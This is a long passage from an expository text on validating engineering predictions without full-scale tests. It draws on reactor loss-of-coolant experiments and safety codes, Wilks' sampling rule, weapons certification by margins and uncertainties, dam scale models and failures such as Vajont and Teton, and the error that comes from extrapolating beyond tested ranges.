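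More tests might have settled such questions, but they were expensive. Ten countries together ran LOFT's last eight experiments for about $100 million, or $12.5 million each, according to the OECD NEA's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project*. The members agreed that the facility was irreplaceable but could not find a way to keep it.

### A full-size vessel without a core

LOFT was larger than Semiscale, but its downcomer was still much smaller than a real one. German engineers removed the remaining doubt about scale with the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), which they operated in Mannheim in the late 1980s. It had a full-size reactor vessel but no nuclear fuel. Equipment in place of the core injected steam and water to imitate what a core would produce.

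In the full-size downcomer, steam could rise on the side near the broken pipe while emergency water fell on the far side. In a narrow downcomer, they have to pass each other in the same small space, so the steam holds back more of the water. Bestion and colleagues conclude that facilities built by the usual scaling methods inevitably let too much emergency water bypass the core.

The error in Semiscale was therefore on the safe side, but engineers could not have learned this by extrapolating from small facilities, because the flow pattern changes with size and scaling works only while the underlying physics stays the same. Researchers have since developed a scaling method that keeps the shape of the downcomer and adjusts the speeds accordingly. It reproduces the full-size bypass well, but they had the UPTF results to check it against.

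A similar problem in the steam generators has no such check. In the 1980s, researchers at LOBI, a facility in Italy, injected cold water into an empty, hot steam generator to restore cooling. A computer program had predicted that the water would collect at the bottom almost at once. The water took a few minutes to collect because steam from the hot walls held it back. Meanwhile, the core overheated until the equipment cut the power.

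LOBI had 1/712 of a plant's volume, so its narrow passages may have exaggerated the delay, as Semiscale's did. Bestion and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no correctly scaled data existed to settle the question, although emergency procedures at existing plants already relied on this method of cooling. A plant may well do better than LOBI, but the Semiscale case is only an analogy and doesn't prove it.

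### Repeating one accident at several sizes

Engineers can look for distortions by running *counterpart tests*, in which facilities of different sizes simulate the same accident. They match the starting pressures and temperatures, scale the break and the emergency water to each facility, and have operators act at the same points in the accident. If the results change steadily with size, they have found a distortion that may also affect their predictions for a plant.

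The best-known set of experiments covers a small break, in which the reactor loses water slowly. Five facilities, from LOBI at 1/712 of a plant's volume to LSTF in Japan at 1/48, got similar overall results. This is good evidence that differences in wall surface and heat loss between the facilities did not control the main course of this accident.

But the gap in size between LSTF and a plant is larger than the gap between LOBI and LSTF. LSTF has about 15 times the volume of LOBI, while a plant has 48 times the volume of LSTF. Pipe diameter increases by a factor of about 4 from LOBI to LSTF, and by a factor of 7 from LSTF to a plant. Agreement among the five facilities therefore cannot rule out a change in the flow that happens only in larger pipes, such as the one UPTF tests showed in the downcomer.

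All five facilities also kept the full height, so they were too narrow for their height. A distortion that affected them all similarly would leave their results in agreement, much as a shared mistake can make several versions of a program give the same wrong answer.

Agreement between facilities is more convincing when their designs differ. Engineers in Taiwan ran counterpart tests in the IIST facility, which has about 1/400 of a plant's volume, reduced height and about a seventh of the normal pressure. Its results for a small break and for a complete loss of electricity agreed well with those from full-height, full-pressure facilities. This makes it less likely that full height or high pressure explains why those facilities agreed with each other, but IIST is also much smaller than a plant, so small size could still be the reason.

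Researchers can account for the difference in size by repeating a full-size experiment in smaller facilities and measuring how far each facility's results differ from the full-size result. So far they can do this only for parts of a plant, such as the UPTF vessel, because nobody has run the whole accident at full size.

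## Computer models that carry test results to the full plant

Temperatures measured in a small facility do not carry over directly to a full-size plant, so engineers use the tests to build and check a computer program, usually called a *code*, that predicts what will happen in the plant.

Analysts can use a computer code to get around scale distortion. To check the code against LOFT, they model LOFT in it, including the short core and the excess of hot metal, and compare the calculated accident with the measured one. Then they model the plant in the same code and simulate the accident again. LOFT's distortions affect both the experiment and its simulation, so they need not invalidate the comparison. But the code's equations have to be right for both LOFT and the plant.

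### Which equations hold at any size

A code starts from the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hold in a plant as well as in a small facility. But these laws provide fewer equations than there are unknowns, as the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) explains. Developers supply the missing equations with *closure relations*, such as a formula for how quickly heat passes from a fuel rod to steam. Many of these formulas are approximations with a limited range. Newton's law of cooling, for example, makes the heat flow proportional to the temperature difference between a surface and the surrounding fluid. It leaves out radiation, so it fails when a very hot surface loses much of its heat that way.

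Developers sometimes choose the constants in these formulas by fitting them to test data. Bestion and colleagues warn that such constants may depend strongly on the size and shape of the test apparatus. They add that even a code that works across the whole range of existing experiments is not guaranteed to work for everything that happens in a plant.

### Verification and validation

Engineers *verify* a code by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and *validate* it by checking that those equations are the right ones for the intended use.

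Verification is necessary because a code only approximates its equations. It divides the plant into cells and the accident into short time steps, and both introduce errors. Engineers can test the code on simple problems that have an exact solution, or make the cells smaller and see whether the answer stops changing. They also check that the calculation doesn't create or lose water or energy, which can happen even if the equations conserve both.

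A code can pass all these checks and still be wrong for its purpose. One common simplification is to treat steam and water as a mixture moving at a single speed. A code could solve the equations for that mixture perfectly, but it could never show steam and water moving in opposite directions, as they did in the UPTF downcomer. Engineers need experiments to find that kind of error.

### The regulator's procedure

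The NRC's procedure covers the whole *evaluation model*, which means the codes together with the assumptions and input data for a particular accident. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006), a notice announcing the procedure, one document advises developers and a companion document guides the staff who review their work. The main steps are:

1. *State the quantity of interest.* For a broken coolant pipe, this is usually the highest cladding temperature, along with how much of the cladding oxidises.
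2. *Rank the phenomena.* The code must model the most important effects accurately but may treat minor ones roughly. The ranking depends on the accident. Westinghouse engineers writing in Nuclear Engineering International explain that in a small break, water trapped in a U-shaped bend of pipe can hold back steam and push down the water level in the core, so the code must predict when the bend will clear. In a large break, it must predict how much emergency water escapes through the broken pipe.
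3. *Assemble the tests.* Separate-effects tests check each physical model over the full range of conditions in the accident and show how uncertain it is. Integral tests check how the models interact. Records from working plants are usually only supporting evidence, because their instruments rarely measure enough detail.
4. *Assess the code.* Developers must freeze one version and use it for every comparison, since even a small change can affect results that seem unrelated. They must also use the same settings for the tests as for the plant.
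5. *Quantify the uncertainty.* The combined uncertainty must be smaller than the margin to the safety limit. If the code predicts a peak of 1,000°C and the limit is 1,204°C, an uncertainty of 150°C is acceptable and one of 250°C is not.

The NRC asks for much less work on simple events. If a pump stops, for instance, only a few effects matter, and there may already be enough full-scale data from working plants. The full procedure is for accidents such as a large pipe break, for which no such data exist.

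### The 59-run rule

Analysts don't know exactly what state a plant would be in when a pipe broke, or the exact value of every constant in the code, so they give each uncertain input a range of possible values and assign a probability to each value. Then they draw a value for every input at random, run the code, and repeat.

Suppose 59 runs all stay below some temperature. If more than 5% of all possible cases were hotter than that, each run would have less than a 95% chance of staying below it, and the chance that all 59 did would be less than

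0.95^59 = 0.048.

The analysts can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases stay below that temperature, because 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.95. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, but with code runs instead of machine trials. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the analysts vary, so the rule is useful when each run is slow. Engineers call it Wilks' formula, after the statistician who published the idea in 1941.

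The rule also works if the analysts take the highest of the 59 results as their estimate. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, tested this at Westinghouse on 2,725 peak temperatures calculated for large pipe breaks. Of these temperatures, 95% were below 966°C. Shockling drew 59 of them at random, noted the highest, and did this 10,000 times. The estimate was too low in about 5% of the trials, as the theory predicts.

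On average, though, the estimate was 1,049°C, which is 83°C too high. Analysts can get closer by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result. With 181 runs, they can use the fifth highest, which averaged 1,004°C. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) also describes limits set by Wilks' method as often more extreme than necessary, and proposes a Bayesian alternative.

Fifty-nine runs are also too few to cover two quantities at once. In Shockling's trials, the highest temperature and the highest oxidation from 59 runs were both high enough only 92% of the time. Analysts who want 95% confidence in both need 93 runs.

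Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, see a weakness in the rule. They drew a set of 58 values from an invented distribution, noted the highest, and drew 1,000 more sets. In 224 of those sets, the highest value was above the highest value in the first set. Pál and Makai conclude that a larger safety margin is needed.

This doesn't contradict the rule, which is only about the level that 95% of cases stay below. The highest value was above that level in 949 of the 1,000 sets, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But the experiment shows how much the highest value varies from set to set. An applicant could exploit this by running five sets of 59 and reporting only the lowest maximum, which would raise the chance of reporting too low a figure from 5% to about 22%. The rule protects the public only if analysts fix the number of runs beforehand and report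 them all.

### Errors in the code itself

The confidence statement applies only to the code's predictions, because the 59 runs are a sample of those predictions. If the code leaves out an important effect, every run will leave it out too. For example, the program that failed to predict LOFT's early quench would probably have missed it in all 59 runs.

Analysts can account for some model error by varying the constants in the closure relations, using ranges taken from separate-effects tests. This covers effects that the code represents inexactly, but not effects that it omits or constants that change at full size.

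Shockling accepts that no code is perfect, and argues that the result still holds for the real plant if the code's only errors are predicted temperatures that are too high. Developers often add pessimistic assumptions for this reason. But the NRC warns that one pessimistic part, such as a heat transfer formula, doesn't make the whole calculation pessimistic, because other parts may be optimistic.

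Confidence can drop sharply if the code predicts temperatures that are too low. Suppose the real plant would always get 44°C hotter than the code predicts. A rough estimate, using a bell curve that closely reproduces Shockling's averages, is that the confidence would fall from 95% to about 75% with 59 runs and to about 40% with 181. More runs lower the confidence because they bring the estimate closer to the code's own answer, which is too low, and remove the margin that had partly offset the error.

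The University of Pisa's method accounts for model error more directly. Analysts collect the differences between a code's predictions and measurements from facilities of several sizes, then extrapolate those differences to the plant. The result includes errors from any cause, as long as they appeared in the experiments. However, the method doesn't show where an error comes from, and the extrapolation could fail if the flow pattern changes at full size, as it did in the downcomer. The method also needs so much data that only Pisa had built the necessary database by 2011.

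### Tuning and blind prediction

Developers improve a code by comparing it with experiments, and regulators judge the code partly by how well it matches experiments. If both use the same experiments, a good match may show only that the developers adjusted the code to fit them.

The NRC gives the example of a code that predicted peak cladding temperatures during reflood well but miscalculated how much of the core's volume was steam, which strongly affects the cooling. At least two errors must have cancelled out, and they might not cancel in a plant, where the proportions are different. The NRC therefore wants developers to compare a code's predictions with every important measurement in a test, so that a good match on the main result cannot hide errors elsewhere.

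That makes tuning harder, but developers still know the test results in advance. A stronger check is a *blind prediction*, in which analysts receive the facility's design and starting conditions and submit their calculations before seeing the results. LOFT's engineers made predictions before their tests, with mixed success.

Giving several teams the same problem is also useful, because their answers show how much depends on the people using the code. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) describes a programme that did this from 2004 to 2010 with 14 teams from ten countries. In one part, the teams calculated LOFT test L2-5 and gave an upper and a lower limit for each main result. Most used Wilks' formula.

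Each team chose which inputs to treat as uncertain, and their estimates of their own accuracy differed. Three teams used the same version of the American code RELAP5. When the organisers ranked ten sets of limits for the first temperature peak from narrowest to widest, these three teams' limits came third, sixth and last. The code and the experiment were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the teams' choices. Glaeser and colleagues considered the methods mature enough for licensing, but stressed that the quality of the results depends on the users' skill and experience.

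This exercise was not blind, since the test had taken place in 1982 and the measurements were available. It is therefore good evidence that analysts disagree about uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that their codes can predict something new. A successful blind prediction would rule out tuning to that test, but it would apply only to the facility tested and would not show that the code is accurate for a full-size plant.

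### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, used to test the complete system. The United States stopped its explosive nuclear tests in 1992. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2006 that the government had adopted a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* as its main way of certifying weapons without these tests.

The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a review that Congress requested, explains how QMU works. Designers identify steps in the explosion that must succeed for the weapon to work. In a two-stage weapon, for example, the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin M is the lowest energy they expect from the first stage minus the energy they think the second stage needs. The uncertainty U is how far the real output could fall below their estimate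 plus how far the real requirement could exceed their estimate of it.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the first stage should release at least 10 and the second needs 7, and that each figure could be off by 1. Then

M/U = (10 − 7) ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5.

A ratio above 1 means the first stage would still release enough energy if both estimates were off by the full amount in the bad direction. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because they may have underestimated U.

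Weapons scientists calculate margins with computer codes and use experiments to help estimate the uncertainties. The most valuable experiments are the old underground tests, which provide the kind of validation data that reactor engineers lack for a large pipe break. But nobody is adding to these data, and the weapons are changing as they age or as factories remake their parts. In 2003, Richard Wagner of Los Alamos National Laboratory said a pivotal question was whether the old measurements are enough to validate predictions for weapons that differ somewhat from those tested.

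Tuning is a problem here too. The Council reports that the codes had four adjustable settings, or "knobs", for parts of the explosion that physicists did not understand in detail. Analysts set them to match data from underground tests and similar experiments. They then often estimated the codes' overall error by comparing them with underground tests, which is likely to make the error look smaller than it would be for a new design. The Council calls the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion.

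The Council's committee, which examined the laboratories' practice in 2007 and 2008, judged the method sound and valuable and wanted the laboratories to use it more. It also found several faults:

- The laboratories had no agreed definition of U. Some estimates used one standard deviation and others two. If the errors of 1 in the example were single standard deviations, using two would double U and cut the ratio from 1.5 to 0.75, with no change in the weapon.
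- Analysts didn't separate numerical errors from errors in the physics. They could therefore blame the physics for a mismatch that really came from cells that were too large, and waste effort trying to correct it. In other words, they were validating codes that they had not fully verified.
- They concentrated on how the results changed when they varied the inputs. This often assumed that an imperfect code was somehow good at calculating such changes.
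- They had not identified every critical stage. In the 2007 assessment, according to the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, they explicitly applied the method to only one performance measure for each type of warhead.

The committee also wanted the laboratories to distinguish between two meanings of "90% reliable" that a single ratio of M to U does not separate. In one case, loose manufacturing makes one weapon in ten fail. In the other, all the weapons are practically identical, and the designers are 90% sure that they all work. Using two weapons raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case, but leaves it at 90% in the second. The second case is pure common-cause failure, and the shared cause is the designers' ignorance.

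The ratio is more useful for following one weapon over time, because some errors in the code will affect the old and new figures alike, as with rankings of a reactor's weaknesses. For example, gas stored in a warhead changes with age, and designers can replace the gas bottle before the ratio gets too low.

The National Research Council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was "close" enough to tested ones. But it found no clear way to measure closeness, or to tell whether a code's error on the next problem would resemble its error on earlier ones. Designers have to judge this from experience, and the Council warned that the number of people able to do so would fall unless the laboratories worked to attract and keep them.

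## Scale models and the first filling of dams

A dam first carries its full load when its owners fill the reservoir. By then the dam is finished and people may be living below it. Weinberg pointed out that nobody could build a trial Aswan High Dam. Engineers can, however, build a small model of a spillway or a lake and run water through it. Such models predict the movement of water well but are much worse at predicting how the ground will behave.

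### Shrinking a wave 200 times

Waves, and water flowing over a spillway, depend mainly on inertia and gravity. The *Froude number* compares the two:

F = V/√(gL)

Here V is the water's speed, L is a length such as its depth, and g is the strength of gravity. If F is the same in the model as at full size, the water moves in nearly the same pattern. Since g does not change, speeds in a 1:200 model must be lower by a factor of √200, or about 14. Time is length divided by speed, so events take about one-fourteenth as long. A 15-centimetre wave in the model represents a 30-metre wave, and a landslide that would last a minute takes about four seconds. Flow rates shrink by a factor of 200^2.5, or about 566,000, so a flood of 100,000 cubic metres per second becomes 177 litres per second.

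Heller explains in *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models* (2011) that no small model can match every force at once. In a 1:200 model, viscosity (the water's internal friction) is about 2,800 times too strong relative to inertia, and surface tension is 40,000 times too strong. Matching viscosity as well, while still using water, would require gravity eight million times stronger than the Earth's. Reactor test facilities have scale distortion for the same kind of reason.

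In a large, fast flow these two forces are so weak that exaggerating them in a model may have little effect on the result. They matter more for ripples, shallow water and air bubbles. In a 1:30 model of the spillway at Gebidem Dam in Switzerland, the jet of water took in air quite differently from the real one. Heller says these errors usually damp the motion, so model waves tend to be too low and die away too soon. Engineers therefore often know which way a result is wrong. They can also repeat a test at several scales, as reactor engineers do in counterpart tests.

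### Why the ground is harder to copy

Soil and rock are harder to scale down. A sand grain 0.2 millimetres across, reduced 200 times, would be as fine as clay, and clay particles stick together. Pugh's *Sediment Transport Scaling for Physical Models* reports that the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western states, chose the sand for its early river models by how fast it sinks rather than by its scaled size.

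A scale model can also be too strong. A model slope at 1/200 scale puts 1/200 of the pressure on its base, so clay that would fail under the real slope can easily support the model. Similarly, a model dam made of the same concrete as the real one would be 200 times too stiff. Heller reports that an error of this kind partly caused the failure of a breakwater at Sines in Portugal.

Better materials could reduce these errors, but a model can contain only the cracks and clay layers that somebody has found. These are contingent facts in Häfele's sense, and they differ from site to site.

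### The slope above Vajont

Vajont Dam stands in a narrow gorge in the Italian Alps, about 100 kilometres north of Venice. It is a thin concrete arch 262 metres high, with its crest 725 metres above sea level. The power company SADE was still building it in March 1959 when a landslide fell into a nearby reservoir and sent a wave over its dam. SADE then had the slopes at Vajont examined.

*History of the 1963 Vaiont slide* (Semenza and Ghirotti, 2000) describes how, that summer, the geologist Semenza found signs of an enormous ancient landslide on Mount Toc, beside the future lake, raising concern that it might move again. Three boreholes did not reveal its sliding surface at the predicted depth.

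SADE began filling the reservoir in February 1960. By the end of October, a crack a metre wide and 2.5 kilometres long had opened across the mountainside, and the ground was moving more than 30 millimetres a day. The crack followed the outline of the ancient landslide. On 4 November, with the lake at about 650 metres above sea level, 700,000 cubic metres of rock slid into the water.

Engineers lowered the lake five metres at a time, waiting ten days after each step, until its surface was at an elevation of 600 metres in January 1961, and the slope stopped moving. Leopold Müller, the consultant in charge of the slope studies, thought they could slow the mountain but not hold it in place. The engineers dug a bypass tunnel in case a slide cut the lake in two, and SADE commissioned a model to find out how high the water could safely stand.

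### Ghetti's tests

Augusto Ghetti of the University of Padua built the model at 1:200 and tested it in 1961 and 1962. He used rounded gravel, 8 to 10 millimetres across, for the sliding mass because a material that deformed more like the real mountainside was too hard to work with. Each pebble would be 1.6 to 2 metres wide at full scale. He held the gravel behind a metal net and released it, sometimes using a pulling system to control its speed.

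A stream divides the unstable slope into an eastern and a western half, and the geology differs between them. Ghetti therefore released the halves separately or one after the other, but never at the same time. Each model slide would have lasted about a minute or more at full size.

With the lake at 700 metres, the worst test released the eastern half of the slide over three minutes and, after a pause, the western half over one minute. The water rose by up to 31.4 metres along the shore and 27 metres at the dam, which would have sent two metres of water over the crest. Ghetti concluded that 700 metres was a level of "absolute safety".

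Ghetti's own tests showed that the height of the wave depended heavily on how fast the mountain would move, which he had assumed and could not determine from the model. In the four tests that released only the western half, the wave at the dam grew from 10 metres to 21 as the duration of the slide fell from 225 seconds to 63.

### The slide of October 1963

SADE began raising the lake again in October 1961. The slope reached 15 millimetres a day only when the water was near 700 metres, about 100 metres higher than when the slope had first moved that fast. Müller inferred that the slope moved mainly when water soaked material for the first time. If so, a level became safer once the lake had reached it. The engineers lowered the lake to 650 metres, the movement stopped, and in April 1963 they started a third filling. The slope stayed still until the lake passed 700 metres, which seemed to confirm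 Müller's idea.

The engineers at Vajont were wrong to think they could control the slope by raising and lowering the lake. Two fillings had been a weak test of that idea, partly because heavy rain had accompanied the movements in late 1962 and could have contributed to them. By September 1963 the lake had reached 710 metres and the slope was moving by 20 millimetres a day. The engineers lowered the water again, but this time the movement accelerated. By early October it was close to 200 millimetres a day, according to *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)*, a history of the disaster.

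On the night of 9 October, with the lake level back at about 700 metres, some 275 million cubic metres of rock fell into the lake in less than 45 seconds. The water climbed more than 200 metres up the opposite side of the valley and at least 40 metres around the rest of the lake. About 25 million cubic metres went over the dam and destroyed the town of Longarone, killing 1,269 of the roughly 1,328 people there. In all, about 2,000 people died.

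The dam itself lost only a little concrete from its crest and is still standing, so it would have passed a test of the structure alone.

### Which mistake mattered most

In 2020 Franci, Cremonesi and colleagues, in *3D Simulation of Vajont Disaster. Part 2*, simulated the slide at full size on a computer and changed Ghetti's assumptions one at a time. The lake stood at 700 metres in each of these runs:

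| What slides | Material | Highest wave at the dam | Highest wave elsewhere in the lake | Duration of the slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | Realistic rock | 125 m | 70 m | 35 s |
| Eastern half | Realistic rock | 100 m | 65 m | 40 s |
| Western half | Realistic rock | 75 m | 60 m | 35 s |
| Western half | Gravel | 15 m | 15 m | 250 s |

Leaving out the eastern half reduces the wave at the dam from 125 metres to 75, a factor of less than two. Replacing the rock with gravel then reduces it to 15 metres, a factor of five. The difference between the two effects is even larger elsewhere in the lake. Franci and colleagues conclude that even half the mountain, with the right material, would have shown that 700 metres was not safe. They did not simulate both halves as gravel, so the share of the error due to each mistake might be somewhat different if they had made the changes in the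 other order.

"Material" here mostly means how slippery the base was. The real mass rested on layers of clay, for which Franci and colleagues used a friction angle of about 11 degrees, compared with 35 degrees for gravel. The gravel moved into the lake at up to 3 metres per second, while the western half, modelled as rock, reached 25 metres per second.

The simulations also suggest that the small size of Ghetti's model caused little error. The gravel slide, simulated at full size, produced a 15-metre wave at the dam, within the 10 to 21 metres that Ghetti measured for the western half. His model seems to have predicted the wave correctly for the slide he tested, but the real landslide was different.

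Franci and colleagues chose the friction values after the disaster, from studies of the exposed surface and its clay, so their work explains the error better than it shows what anyone could have predicted in 1961. But some of the missing information was available then. Semenza had identified a single ancient landslide, and after October 1960 a crack marked its whole outline.

Lowering the lake further would have reduced the flood but not prevented it. With the water at 625 metres, 75 metres below Ghetti's safe level, the simulated wave still passed about 25 metres above the crest. The peak flow over the dam was 23,000 cubic metres per second, compared with 200,000 for a lake at 700 metres. These figures assume that the same mass would have fallen with the lake at 625 metres, which may be too pessimistic, since the movement had stopped when engineers lowered the lake in earlier years.

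### How often new dams fail

Filling a reservoir tests the real dam on its real foundation, including any undetected cracks. Serious defects often appear during filling or soon afterwards.

The International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD 2019) calculated the share of dam failures that happened during construction, first filling or the first five years of operation. The share was 30% for dams built before 1901 and between 46% and 59% for dams built in each quarter of the twentieth century. It was 100% for dams built since 2000, but that figure covers only ten failures, and dams that new could not yet have failed after thirty years of operation.

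Other records give lower shares. India's Central Water Commission lists 36 failures, of which 16, or 44%, happened in the first five years. In the United States the share is about 30%, based on figures in *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023). The databases count different things. ICOLD covers mainly dams over 15 metres high, while NPDP, a Stanford University database, has 1,645 American failures, 94% of them at smaller dams. Dupuis and colleagues also count uncontrolled releases of water that fell well short of a collapse.

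Rates per dam-year are more informative than shares because they account for how many dams of each age exist. Dupuis and colleagues found 1.83 failures per 1,000 dam-years in the first five years and 0.26 between the ages of 20 and 50, a sevenfold difference. At these rates, an American dam has about a 0.9% chance of failing in its first five years, slightly more than in the thirty years from age 20 to 50.

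They describe their rates as rough orders of magnitude, since many old failures went unrecorded. But they found the early peak among dams of every construction era, so record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain it. Down To Earth's *Newly built dams in low-income countries failing increasingly* describes a 2025 study of large dams worldwide that also found the peak. The study found that the problem was especially important for new embankment dams, which are made of earth or rock, while recent concrete dams had become more resilient.

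The databases disagree far more about failure rates after a dam's early period. Opyrchał (2026), in *Hazard function, reliability function and mean time to failure of dams*, used older ICOLD data to estimate 8.7 failures per million dam-years after that period. The American figure for dams aged 20 to 50 is 260 per million, about 30 times as high. The inclusion of small dams and minor failures probably explains much of the gap, but an engineer could defend either number as a starting estimate for a particular dam.

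### Teton, 1976

The Bureau of Reclamation's Teton Dam in Idaho was an embankment 93 metres high. Its core was made of stiff, brittle silt that washed away easily, and the dam stood on rock full of open joints. It had no filters, which are layers of graded sand and gravel that let water drain from a dam but hold back the soil. A leak could therefore carry soil out of the core, widening its path and allowing it to carry out more. Engineers call this process internal erosion.

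In the spring of 1976 the lake rose towards its design level faster than planned, because runoff was unusually high and the outlet works, which were meant to let operators release water and control the rise, were unfinished. On 5 June a leak near the right-hand end of the dam washed away the embankment, and 11 people died.

Slower filling might not have saved the dam. Miedema reports in *Selected Case Histories of Dam Failures and Accidents Caused by Internal Erosion* that engineers generally blame the missing filters and drains and the poor treatment of the foundation, faults that would have been there at any filling speed. But slower filling might have revealed the leak while there was less water behind the dam, and working outlets would have given the operators a way to respond.

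The bureau had received an earlier warning at Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming, which also had an easily eroded core and no filters. Internal erosion damaged that dam during its first filling in 1965 but did not destroy it. Other dams had the same design weakness.

### Filling in stages

Engineers can make first filling safer by raising the water in steps, with hold points like those used in commissioning a nuclear plant. Piezometers measure water pressure in the dam and the ground, survey markers show movement, and channels below the dam collect leakage so that staff can measure its flow and check it for soil. If the readings are worse than expected, the operators hold the water level or lower it.

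The American soil engineer Ralph Peck set out the reasoning behind this in 1969 and called it the *observational method*. Engineers first investigate the site well enough to know its general character. They then work out the most probable conditions and the worst ones that the evidence allows, and design for the probable case. Before building, they choose what to measure, calculate the readings to expect in both cases, and decide how to respond to every serious departure they can foresee. During the work, they compare the actual readings with the calculated ones and change the design if necessary.

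The method saves money because engineers do not have to build for the worst case everywhere. The saving is justified only if they have prepared a response that can work in time. Peck held that engineers should not use the method if they cannot alter the design during construction.

Vajont had many of the outward features of this method. The engineers filled the lake in stages, measured the slope's movement and lowered the water when the slope sped up. But lowering the lake was their main response, and they had no adequate plan if that failed. The remaining option was to evacuate the valley, yet officials gave no clear warning downstream, partly because Ghetti's result had led them to think the lake was already low enough to prevent serious harm.

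Engineers also need time to respond to warning signs. Picketberg Dam in South Africa filled at a modest 33 feet in five weeks, but Miedema records that it broke less than a day after a major leak appeared. Malpasset, an arch dam in southern France, was finished in 1954 and took another five years to fill, according to UNDRR's *Dam Failure*. Surveyors measured abnormal movement there in the summer of 1959, but their results took four months to reach the designer. The dam collapsed that December after a flash flood raised the lake to a new height, and more than 400 people died.

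### Floods and earthquakes after filling

Filling the reservoir tests a dam against the weight and pressure of still water, but not against slow deterioration. Uljua Dam in Finland had worked for 20 years when its leakage increased and turned muddy, and Miedema classes the incident as a near-failure.

The first filling of a dam also doesn't test it against rare events, because engineers can't produce them on demand. Suppose a spillway must handle a flood with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The chance of such a flood in the dam's first century is about 1%, so nearly all such spillways will go a hundred years without carrying the flood they were designed for.

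ICOLD found that dams aged 20 or more fail most often during floods. Where the size of the flood was known, 59 dams failed in floods smaller than the one they were designed for and 33 in larger ones. This is partly because smaller floods are much more frequent, but some of the dams' spillways also malfunctioned. ICOLD attributes only seven failures to earthquakes, but this does not give a failure rate for strong shaking, because ICOLD does not count how many dams have survived it.

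Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, had been in service for almost fifty years when heavy rain filled its lake in February 2017. The concrete chute of its main spillway broke up while carrying less water than it had carried in earlier floods. Operators cut the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until it ran for the first time over the emergency spillway, a concrete weir above a bare hillside. The flow was only a few per cent of what the designers had allowed for, but it eroded the hillside so quickly that officials feared the weir would collapse and ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The operators then lowered the lake by sending more water down the broken chute, and the weir held.

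Past performance was not reliable evidence of how either spillway would perform. The emergency spillway had no operating record, and although the main spillway had a good one, its concrete and the weathered rock beneath it had since changed.

Afterwards, engineers built a 1:50 Froude-scaled model of Oroville's main chute at Utah State University, according to the *Book of Full Papers* of a hydraulic engineering symposium. The university's laboratory has made such models since 1965, according to *Scaled Physical Modeling* (2024). A model like this can show how fast and how deep the water runs at flows that may not occur in the real chute for centuries. To learn whether the slabs will stay in place, engineers still have to examine the rock at Oroville.

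## Predicting performance outside the tested range

Engineers often have to *extrapolate*, or predict performance at sizes, temperatures or loads beyond those in their data. The best justification for an extrapolation is a physical law that they know holds in both the tested conditions and the predicted ones. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets navigators calculate a spacecraft's path through a region that no spacecraft has visited. Without such a law, engineers can fit a trend to the data and extend it, but they need a reason to think that no new mechanism becomes dominant between the two sets of conditions.

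A good fit to the test data is not enough reason to trust a prediction outside the tested range. A steel bar under light loads stretches in proportion to the load, so the measurements fall almost perfectly on a straight line. Above a certain load the steel yields and stretches far more, and no one could predict that load from the earlier measurements.

### How the error grows with distance

Suppose engineers test machines of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and fit a power law, y = Cx^a, in which x is the size and y the performance. (AI developers use formulas of this type to predict how larger models will perform.) On logarithmic scales a power law is a straight line. Let u be the number of doublings from the smallest machine, so the tests run from u = 0 to u = 4. If each measurement has a random error of about 10%, the standard error of the fitted line is

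10% × √(1/5 + (u − 2)²/10).

Here 5 is the number of tests, 2 is the average value of u in those tests, and 10 is the sum of the squared distances from that average. The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line and the second from uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope has little effect on predictions near the data, but the effect grows with every doubling.

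| Size | 95% error in the predicted trend |
|---|---|
| 4, the middle of the tests | a factor of 1.09 |
| 16, the largest machine tested | a factor of 1.16 |
| 64 | a factor of 1.30 |
| 1,024 | a factor of 1.65 |

This calculation assumes that one power law holds over the whole range. Suppose performance grows as x^1.5 up to size 32 but only as x^0.5 above it, because a new kind of loss appears. The fit to the five tests would still be excellent, but the prediction at size 1,024 would be 32 times too high. More tests between sizes 1 and 16 would narrow the error band without revealing the problem. A single test at size 128 would probably reveal it, because the prediction there would already be four times too high.

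### Radiation at low doses

The effect of low doses of radiation was Weinberg's first example of a trans-scientific question. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutations in mice. Standard-setting bodies accepted a yearly public dose of about 150 millirems, which for X-rays is roughly 0.15 roentgens. If the effect is proportional to the dose, that dose would raise the mutation rate by 0.15/30, or half a per cent.

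Experimenters would need about 8 billion mice to confirm that figure directly with 95% confidence, because mutations are rare and such a small increase must be distinguished from chance differences between irradiated and unirradiated mice. They would still need 195 million for 60% confidence, which is not much better than guessing.

Scientists therefore extrapolate from high doses, and the answer depends on the curve they assume. If the effect grows with the square of the dose, the same 30-roentgen result implies an increase of (0.15/30)², or 0.0025%, which is 200 times smaller than the linear estimate. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm, the increase may be zero. Weinberg noted that indirect experiments supported the quadratic curve for X-rays, but he called them only suggestive because they also extrapolated from high doses. Checking the quadratic prediction directly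 would take about 40,000 times as many mice as checking the linear one, because the number needed rises with the inverse square of the effect.

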